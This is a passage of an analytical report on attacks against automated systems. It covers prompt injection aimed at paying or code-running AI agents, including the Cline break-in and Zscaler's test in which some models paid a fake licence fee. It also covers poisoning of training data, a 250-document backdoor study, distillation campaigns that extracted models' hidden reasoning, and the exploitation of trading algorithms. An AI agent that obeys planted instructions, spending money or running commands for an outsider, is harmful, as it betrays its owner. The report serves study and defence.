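Microsoft did not measure whether any assistant went on to recommend one of the 31 companies. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier results. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells an assistant and the security software it suggests for finding such links. The sample came only from email, so it probably misses many buttons on ordinary websites.

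Applicants, authors and marketers all planted text for everyday gain, and they risked little. An applicant might lose one application, and a company might be embarrassed.

### Agents that can pay or run code

The damage from an obeyed instruction depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its user. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, may be able to spend money, send email or run commands on a computer.

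Several of the pages the security companies reported target agents that can make payments. The person behind the PayPal page hid in its code an instruction to send $5,000, along with a payment link and the steps to follow. Sewani regards this detail as proof that the attack was ready for use. The page might equally be an experiment, and few owners would let an agent send $5,000 without asking them.

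The first campaign in Zscaler's report is more plausible. The site poses as the manual for some programming software, and its owner tuned it to appear in search results when a programmer, or a programmer's agent, looks up an error. The owner uses hidden text and data meant for search engines to tell the agent that buying a $3 licence will fix the error, and includes a payment link. Anyone who pays in cryptocurrency gets a fake key. Zscaler traced ten similar projects to the same account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human visitors see the same payment options, so the owner could also make money from people.

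Zscaler built its own agent, gave it simulated money with no spending limit, told it to work independently and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. In the DeBank case, no model treated the imitation as trustworthy when it also had access to the real site, but two of the 26 did without that access. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a closed test environment.

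Each payment is only $3, so the page's owner needs 334 of them to collect $1,000. If agents on the web fell for the page as often as the tested models did, that would take visits from about 2,200 agents able to make payments. The cryptocurrency account on the page had received money, but in amounts larger than $3, and Zscaler thinks its owner may have used it for earlier schemes.

None of these reports identifies a victim whose agent paid. That is only limited evidence that no agent did, because a search of web pages can find the hidden instructions but not any resulting payments. A $3 charge for a programming tool would look normal on a company's card statement. The agent's owner might never notice it, or might notice it and assume the agent had made a silly purchase.

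An injection led to a real break-in in early 2026. Cline, a maker of AI programming tools, used a language model to sort the problem reports that strangers filed on its public GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an instruction in the title of a report could make the model run commands, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to release its software. Khan published this on 9 February 2026, and Cline quickly switched off the vulnerable system. But eight days later someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline's program, which also installed an AI agent called OpenClaw on the user's computer. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

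According to Khan, somebody had found the test version of the attack and used it on Cline. The intruder could then run software on thousands of other people's machines, and used this access to install a legitimate, free program without the owners' consent. There is no known financial loss, and the intruder's motive is unclear.

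## Poisoned training data and copied models

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so its effect lasts until the owner retrains the model without the bad data, whereas planted instructions work only while the model is reading them. Model extraction copies a model to take its value, and in 2026 it became a subject of dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

### How poisoning works

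The word-counting spam filter shows how poisoning works. Suppose it has learned from 1,000 spam messages, 200 of which contain "refinance", and 1,000 genuine ones, 10 of which do. The word is 20 times as common in spam. A spammer now sends 190 messages containing it to their own accounts and marks each one "not junk". After retraining, the filter finds the word in 200 of the 1,190 messages labeled genuine, or 17%, and in 20% of spam. The word is now only 1.2 times as common in spam, so it barely counts against a message.

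The spammer had to supply about 9% of the training data. Nobody could supply that much for a language model trained on billions of web pages, but an attacker may not need to. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for a small model as for one trained on over 20 times as much text. An odd phrase is an easy target because hardly any other documents train the model to respond to it differently.

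Getting material into a training set can also be cheap. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and when an address lapses, anyone can buy it and put up a different picture. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of one widely used collection.

These are laboratory results, and Raff and colleagues rate poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic for most companies. They searched for real cases and found none apart from Tay, which their method excluded. They recommend attaching a digital signature to each item and its label so that later tampering can be detected, and reverting to older data if necessary. A signature doesn't help if the item was already bad when it arrived, as in the real cases below.

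### The users who corrupted Tay

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to chat with young Americans and learn from the conversations. Within hours, users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Some of them had organised on the message board 4chan. Microsoft withdrew Tay after about 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". Tay seems to have composed other offensive replies itself, but Microsoft didn't say how much of the bot's behaviour came from what it had learned that day. Tay is therefore a weaker example of poisoning than its fame suggests.

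The users gained amusement and attention, and the harm to Microsoft was mostly embarrassment. Raff and colleagues point out that Microsoft let the model update itself from live Twitter data without anyone approving the result. Having a person review each update would have been far less trouble than the scandal was.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

Two free programs from a University of Chicago team led by Ben Zhao let illustrators poison training data. The team designed Glaze, released in March 2023, to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to damage generators trained on an artist's pictures without permission.

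Both use gradients. An image generator's software converts each training picture into a list of numbers that describes its content and style. Write Φ for that conversion, x for the artist's picture and x* for a different picture, such as the same scene in another painter's style. The program searches for a change δ that makes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x*)‖

as small as possible, while keeping δ faint enough that people see nearly the same picture. With Nightshade, x* shows a different object. A drawing of a dog gets numbers close to those of a cat, and a generator that learns from enough such drawings starts to produce cats when someone asks for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could disrupt a single request to Stable Diffusion XL, a generator that anyone can download. The number is small for the same reason as before: a training set may hold hundreds of millions of pictures,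 but few of them go with any one word.

Glaze and Nightshade are the clearest exception to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. The programs do the calculation, so the artists who use them don't need to understand it. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and the two programs together had almost nine million downloads by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download every new version and never post an altered picture.

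Independent researchers have found ways around both programs. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple steps, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary software before training on it, could defeat Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 a group including Cambridge researchers presented LightShed, which recognised pictures treated with Nightshade more than 99.9% of the time and could remove most of the change. Artists are also at a disadvantage because they can't alter a copy that a company already has, while the company can wait for a better way to clean it.

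Nightshade is not known to have damaged any commercial image generator. Zhao's team says the aim is to make training on pictures without permission more expensive. That could work even if every company cleaned its data, but nobody has published a measurement of the added cost. The artists are trying to protect themselves, as are the website owners who plant text telling AI companies to stay away.

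### Propaganda written for machines

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum described it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few visitors and are awkward to use, so the project suspected that they were really meant for software that collects text for language models. It called the practice "LLM grooming".

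In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Russian disinformation network. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and while posing as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. The rate is high partly because of the questions NewsGuard chose, since ordinary users rarely ask for help with Russian disinformation.

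Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in a study published that August. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. The references came mostly in answers to narrow questions about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attributed the results to these "data voids", where a search finds little except propaganda, and concluded that the evidence didn't show successful grooming.

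Neither study can show whether the propaganda got into the models' training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and 56 of the 450 answers NewsGuard tested linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests the chatbots had just found them. In that case the publisher has influenced a search without poisoning the model, and the company can fix the problem by removing the sites from its search results. To show poisoning, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the articles, which usually only the developer can do.

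The network's owners would probably continue anyway. Republishing articles automatically costs very little, and they may also value any readers they get from ordinary search engines.

### Google's trap for Bing

In 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results, and used data poisoning to find out. Its engineers made up about 100 nonsense search terms and arranged for Google to return an unrelated page for each. A search for "hiybbprqag", for example, led to a seating plan for a theatre in Los Angeles. About 20 engineers then searched for these terms on computers running Microsoft's browser and toolbar, and clicked on the planted results. Within a couple of weeks, Bing was returning the same pages for seven to nine of the terms.

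Microsoft denied copying and said that Bing learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share them, as one of about a thousand signals. Both accounts can be true. The trap showed that Bing learned from what people did on Google, but it couldn't show how much this affected ordinary searches, because a few clicks were the only information Bing had about a nonsense word. Raff and colleagues note that Google took no legal action and that the affair had almost no effect on its market share. They take the affair as evidence that poisoning is useful to defenders, who can mark their data and watch for it in someone else's product.

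### Copying a model through its answers

Bing learned from its own users' clicks. In model extraction, the copier questions the model directly:

1. They obtain access, usually by opening accounts.
2. They write questions that exercise the skills they want and send them in bulk.
3. They save each answer with its question and discard the bad ones.
4. They train their own model to give the saved answers.

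If xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the saved answer and w the weights of the copier's model, the fourth step adjusts w to make the sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over all the pairs as large as possible. In words, the training makes the saved answers more and more probable as responses to those questions. (Someone on the staff who takes the files, a risk that trading firms also face, can skip all four steps.)

AI developers call this distillation, and they routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and published the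 work openly in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, which it produces before its final reply. Companies hide or summarise this text partly to stop copying, but the software may give the customer an encrypted copy, or a reference to the stored text, to send back with the next question. Copiers found they could paste this into a new conversation and ask the model to write out the reasoning in plain words. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers did the same with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using a weaker model from each company to reveal a stronger one's reasoning, until the companies blocked the method.

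### The argument that building is easier

Raff and colleagues doubted that many people would bother to copy a model. They argued that copying takes time and money that could be spent on building a model, and that the copier always stays behind because the copy is at best as good as the original. They also argued that capable models soon become available anyway. Their example was OpenAI's GPT, which Microsoft licensed. Within a year or so, volunteers had reproduced much of its ability and released the results for free.

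Raff and colleagues' main example is the translation model, which researchers copied for only one pair of languages. A set of n languages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so copying a service with 102 languages would take 5,151 rounds, each with its own collection of real sentences. Raff and colleagues argue that at that scale, a company might as well build its own translation system.

That calculation assumes that the copier wants every language pair. A firm that translates only between Korean and English needs one pair, and a firm that wants all 102 languages could copy the 101 pairs that include English and translate everything else in two steps. The argument is weaker still for a general-purpose language model, where answers to programming questions can improve a rival's abilities on many tasks. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings describe the average company and that a particular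 attacker might rate things differently. They first made the argument in 2023, before any of the accusations described below.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

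| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

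The September counts total about 190 million, but they cover different periods, so the table is a poor guide to who copied most. In June, Anthropic had told US lawmakers that Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Risky Biz's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period partly overlaps the later count's, so the two can't be added.

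At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night. That is too fast for someone typing, but a programmer's AI agent can easily match it on a busy day, so Anthropic relied on other evidence. It says that technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

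The September report also describes companies that did more than send prepared questions. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and kept some for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. One company that Anthropic doesn't name used trial and error far more systematically than a phisher who blurs a logo. It sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

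OpenAI reported a smaller campaign against its own models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and related activity by more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that one organisation was behind all the activity. It counted only requests that used a particular method of extracting hidden reasoning, and some of them may have failed, so its total isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

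The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies and called copying "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The document has at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on answers collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek released more versions of V3 later that year, so perhaps only the dates are wrong.

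### The replies

The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and accused the US of double standards, and that in July the Chinese government had accused American companies of training on Chinese models' output. Moonshot declined to comment in September, but had earlier denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to its design. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

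The charge of double standards has some basis. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter urging lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted by Caixin Global (2026) said the American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

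Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published their account records. Both companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers said in July there was no proof against Kimi K3. The government agencies later alleged that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention that model.

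A chatbot's claim that another company made it is popular but weak evidence of copying, because people have posted so many chatbot conversations online that a model could learn to say this from ordinary web pages. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its maker, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute.

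Stronger support comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also a Reuters story. It cites an unnamed person close to the accused, who said better defences against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If building the model without distillation had been easier, losing access to American models' answers would not have delayed it.

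### What the copiers were buying

The dispute concerns one stage of building a model. A developer first trains the model on enormous amounts of general text, which takes most of the computing power, and then refines it on worked examples. Blocking distillation mainly affects the second stage, says Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The accused companies did the first stage themselves and allegedly took the worked examples, which are expensive to produce in other ways.

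By a rough calculation, collecting a model's answers can cost less than paying specialists to write them. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $3.8 million. Paying specialists $5 apiece for just 1 million worked answers would cost $5 million. Sending long documents with the questions would raise the first figure, while using stolen payment cards and shared subscriptions, both part of the accusations, would lower it.

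A copier stays behind the original, as Raff and colleagues said, but a slightly weaker model can still sell well at a much lower price. It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Copiers respond to how hard a model is to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, found that its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Companies have since made models' hidden reasoning much harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original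 protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Final answers are harder to protect because they are what customers pay for.

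## Trades that exploited a known pricing algorithm

A market maker has to show its prices to strangers, much as an AI company has to show its answers to customers. Anyone who trades with a market maker's program can watch how it responds, and may learn to trigger responses they can profit from. The best-documented case comes from Norway, where two day traders did this to a program run by the brokerage firm Timber Hill. The country's supreme court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), described their method in its judgment of 2 May 2012, by which time neither side disputed the facts.

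### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill's program made a market in several shares on the Oslo stock exchange, usually all day, and set the price and size of its own orders. The two traders, whom Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, used internet brokers and did not know each other. Each noticed that the program moved both its prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. They exploited this in three phases:

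1. The trader bought a large block of shares at the program's normal selling price. The program then raised both its prices, and the trade confirmation told the trader that Timber Hill was on the other side.
2. The trader bought a few shares at the new price, far fewer than the program was offering. The program cancelled the rest of its offer and posted higher prices. The trader repeated this until the program's buying price was well above the price of the original block.
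3. The trader sold all the shares back to the program, in several trades if necessary. The program lowered its prices as it bought, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

The traders also did this in reverse. They sold a large block, pushed the price down with small sales and bought the shares back for less.

Suppose, for illustration, that the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and that every trade moves both prices by half a krone. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100. The trader then makes ten purchases of 20 shares, paying 100.50 a share for the first lot and 105 for the last, which adds 20,550 kroner to the bill. The program's buying price has now risen to 104.50, and the trader holds 1,200 shares that cost 120,550 kroner. If the program buys 300 at a time, they sell for

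300 × (104.50 + 104.00 + 103.50 + 103.00) = 124,500 kroner,

a profit of 3,950 kroner before commission. The falling price cost the trader 900 kroner compared with selling everything at 104.50.

Write s for the program's spread, d for the amount each trade moves them, n for the number of small purchases and m for the number of equal-sized sales. The gain on each share in the original block is then

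(n + 1)d − s − (m − 1)d/2,

which here is 5.50 − 1 − 0.75 = 3.75 kroner. Each small purchase adds half a krone to the value of all 1,000 shares and ties up only about 2,000 kroner. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, selling 1,200 shares would have pushed the price down as far as buying them had pushed it up, and the trader would have lost money.

The method worked only in thinly traded shares, where few other buyers and sellers could disturb the prices. Even then, the traders had to finish within a few minutes in case somebody did. They chose shares in the energy company Hafslund and the shipping companies Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell. They intended their orders to be filled, and they sometimes lost money.

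Timber Hill's program followed fixed rules and was not a machine-learning model, but the case shows how little access such an attack can require. The traders never saw the program's code. They worked out its rule from its visible prices, as someone with only black-box access to a model would have to do.

### Why the traders went free

The exchange's surveillance system was the first to detect the pattern, and it set off automatic alarms several times. On 14 March 2008 the head of surveillance suspended trading in Odfjell's shares because their price was swinging so much. Prosecutors later charged one trader with 42 instances of market manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Before brokers' fees, the first had gained 243,000 kroner (about $45,000 at the time) and the second 156,442 kroner (about $30,000), which is between 5,000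 and 6,000 kroner per instance for each of them.

In October 2010 the Oslo district court gave the traders suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted both a year later, and the supreme court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices, and so fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but the majority acquitted. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, pointed out that the wording also covers ordinary conduct, such as splitting a large order into small ones to hide one's interest in a share. The courts therefore had to decide whether the conduct was bad enough to punish, mainly by considering how the market regarded it and what harm it could do.

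Webster conceded that the traders had plainly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. But the court's expert witnesses and many people in the market considered the method acceptable. The traders gave no false information and traded on too small a scale to do much harm. They usually bought only part of what the program offered, so other traders had little reason to conclude that the shares had become more valuable. Timber Hill also stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which made the market work better.

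Webster's most general argument was that a firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept that some traders will take advantage of it, since a better program might cost more than the losses. The judge was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a pattern the firm had chosen, but expressed doubt about this conclusion.

Judge Tønder dissented, arguing that the traders had created false prices only to profit from them. If they had wanted to correct a fault in the market, they could have reported it to the regulator, but they exploited it for months until the exchange caught them. A human market maker would soon have noticed the losses and changed tactics, but the program kept repeating the same mistake. Tønder also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered, because an executive at the bank DnB NOR had complained several times that price swings in one of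 the shares were affecting the bank's products.

Tønder's argument about improving the market is more convincing, since the traders would have earned more if Timber Hill had never fixed its program. But Webster's point about cost fits the sums involved. Together the two men made about 400,000 kroner in just over four months, which a large trading firm might not notice or might think too little to justify rewriting its software.

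### Bots that trade in public

The Norwegian traders had to guess how the pricing program worked, but traders on Ethereum, a network that keeps a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions, can see much more. New transactions usually wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds a batch of them, called a block, to the ledger. The network picks a validator to do this every 12 seconds. Trading bots scan the queue for orders they can profit from, and anyone can look up every trade a bot has made.

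The most common target is a large order on an exchange such as Uniswap, which sets prices by a fixed formula instead of an order book. In the simplest version, a pool holds x units of ether (Ethereum's currency) and y units of some token, and every trade must leave x times y unchanged, apart from a small fee. Suppose the pool holds 100 ether and 1,000,000 tokens, and someone in the queue wants to spend 10 ether. A bot spends 10 ether first and receives 90,909 tokens. The customer's 10 ether then buy only 75,758. The bot sells its tokens back to the pool for about 11.8 ether, a profit of about 1.8 ether before fees.

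In a sandwich attack, a bot buys a token just before a customer's purchase raises the price, then sells it just after. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a bot that made about $128 this way on 10 May 2025 from a customer who was spending 0.83 ether. The customer received about 157 million units of a token called RATO, but would have received 167 million at the price the bot had paid. The paper also cites an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

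A bot like this buys whenever it calculates that it will profit, so anyone who can reproduce the calculation can place an order that will make it buy. In March 2021 one trader made a token called Salmonella, which recorded every purchase as delivered in full but gave buyers other than its maker only a tenth of what they bought. The trader then queued orders for it to attract bots. According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), a bot connected with the mining group Ethermine spent about 130 ether, or $250,000, on this and a similar token. The trick earned less within days because other bots' owners learned to check for such tokens.

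Later attackers used tokens as bait to steal the bots' own funds. Many bots keep their money in a program on Ethereum that pays out only if the owner's account started the transaction. The attacker hides code in a token, and the code runs when a bot tries to trade the token. It then calls the bot's program to transfer the money to the attacker, and the transfer goes through because the owner's account did start the transaction.

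Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, searched for these thefts in 65.8 million transactions sent to 6,554 bots between January 2021 and May 2025. They first looked for payments out of a bot that followed a call from an unfamiliar program, which gave 164,404 candidates. They then searched those for one malicious pattern, which left 104 cases, and manual checks confirmed all of them. The attackers took about $2.76 million from 36 bots, an average of $26,500 per theft.

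Only three of the 104 thefts had been publicly reported. This is unusually direct evidence of how many attacks a search of news stories can miss, and the researchers could collect it because Ethereum records every payment. Their count is also a minimum, since they searched for only one pattern.

The amount an attacker could take was limited, though. Yang and colleagues wrote working attacks against 394 of the bots and tested them only on a private copy of the network. On 5 June 2025, those bots held about $566,000 in major tokens that an attacker could have taken. The total would have been $10.6 million if the attacker had hit each bot when its holdings were largest.

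The largest known theft of this kind came a year later. The target was Jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known sandwich bot, with 6.4 million transactions across two versions. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes how an attacker made fake tokens and let the bot earn small, real profits from them over 97 blocks. During these trades the bot also gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its own funds. It never withdrew that permission, and in June 2026 the attacker used it to take about $7.5 million. Torpey's (2026) *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* gives the same figure, although some reports had put the loss at $15 million. The bot's operator asked the attacker to return half the money.

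Unlike the Norwegian traders, who exploited only Timber Hill's pricing rule, these thieves used the bots' trading rules to draw them into a trap, then took the money through a dishonest token or a gap in the bot's security. Published accounts also describe the bots as calculating profits from known formulas, so these thefts are no better evidence of attacks on machine learning than the Norwegian case.

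### The brothers who baited three traders' bots

The most expensive case of baiting led to a criminal trial. In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from three traders' bots in roughly 12 seconds. They needed to control the order of transactions in a block, so they became validators. ForkLog reports that they set up 16 validators with 529.5 ether, then worth about $880,000, most of it for the deposit that the network requires.

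Most validators leave the assembling of blocks to specialists, using software called MEV-Boost. An intermediary, the relay, keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator signs a commitment to publish it. This is meant to stop validators from rearranging other people's trades. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe how the brothers got around it:

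1. They put eight orders for little-traded tokens in the public queue, timed for a block that one of their validators would propose. The bots prepared to buy the tokens first and sell them afterwards.
2. The validator signed the commitment with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents.
3. The network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers could publish their own version. They kept the bots' purchases and replaced their eight buying orders with sales of the same tokens.
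4. The bots' purchases drove up the prices and the brothers sold at the top, which left the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

The network fined the validator about 1 ether for signing two blocks, roughly $1,800 at the time.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether any of this was deceptive. In *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the brothers had studied the victims' trading behaviour for months, used shell companies to hide their identities and refused to return the money. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* adds that the indictment listed online searches for "how to wash crypto". The prosecutor argued at a later hearing, covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, that the brothers had designed the bait for these particular bots and that both the switched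 orders and the false signature were deceptive. According to its published specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and its makers fixed the flaw within a day.

The defence replied that a trader who places an order in a public queue makes no promise about what will happen next. Neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service to break, and one of the brothers' lawyers called the fine for double signing a disincentive and not a rule. The bots were themselves designed to profit at another trader's expense. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, argued in a brief that the government was using a fraud law to impose new rules retroactively, since prosecutors did not claim that the brothers had broken any existing rule for software developers.

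The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* quotes a juror who said the difficulty was "understanding the law".

On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a falsehood that could influence its recipient, and Clarke found that prosecutors hadn't proved one. Traders don't agree to be sandwiched when they place an order, so the brothers had not promised the bots that they could profit from the bait. The zeros in the signature were false, but they didn't affect the relay, which never checked those fields. *Code is Law*, from Protos, quotes Clarke describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Clarke also stressed that the ruling did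 not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed some other crime. Prosecutors declined to comment, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

Clarke's reasoning about the signature is the more surprising part, because the brothers obtained the block's contents only by sending a commitment they knew to be invalid. By this reasoning, the false commitment was legally harmless because the relay didn't check the fields, even though checking them would have led it to refuse the request. The finding about the bait is easier to accept, because every trader in the queue conceals some intentions and the bots' owners had relied on their own prediction of what an order would do.

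Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 borrowed millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the trading platform Mango Markets against almost worthless collateral. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but in 2025 another judge threw out one fraud conviction because prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the same judge overturned his two other convictions, for commodities fraud and manipulation, because prosecutors had not shown that those offences took place in New York, where he was tried.

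The Norwegian and American courts acquitted for nearly opposite reasons. Norway's judges found that the traders' conduct met the legal definition of manipulation but decided, narrowly, not to punish it. Clarke found that the brothers had not committed fraud under the law, and noted that they were trading outside any regulated market with rules against their conduct. Neither court doubted that the defendants had deliberately exploited a program's predictable behaviour for money, but a count of convictions would include none of them.

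## False orders placed to mislead trading algorithms

The Norwegian day traders had to buy and sell real shares, because Timber Hill's program moved its prices in response to trades. Many trading algorithms also react to orders waiting in the order book. In spoofing, a trader exploits this by placing orders they intend to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. When the target is a program, spoofing is an attack on its input, much like adding harmless words to a spam advertisement. The US Congress outlawed spoofing in futures markets in 2010, and trials since then have produced sworn testimony from attackers, a programmer and victims. Such testimony hardly exists for other kinds of attack.

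### How a false order changes an estimate

A trading program needs an estimate of what a share is worth at this moment. It could take the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, but that ignores how many shares are waiting on each side. A common refinement is the size-weighted price. Write b and a for the best buying and selling prices, and B and A for the number of shares waiting at each. The estimate is

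(b × A + a × B) / (A + B),

so a long queue of buyers pulls it up towards the selling price. Suppose someone bids 100.00 for 100 shares and someone else offers 100 shares at 100.10. The estimate is 100.05. Now a false bid for 900 more shares arrives at 100.00:

(100.00 × 100 + 100.10 × 1,000) / 1,100 ≈ 100.09.

The estimate has risen by four cents although nobody has traded.

Suppose also that the spoofer is the person offering 100 shares at 100.10, and that another firm is using a program to buy shares. The program pays the offered price only if it is within two cents of the estimate, and otherwise waits for a lower price. At first the offer is five cents above the estimate, so the program waits. The false bid reduces the gap to about one cent, and the program buys. The spoofer then cancels the bid for 900 shares, having received $10 more than by selling to the genuine bidder at 100.00.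 A smaller false bid would have nearly the same effect, because the first 300 false shares narrow the gap from five cents to two, and the next 600 narrow it by only about one more.

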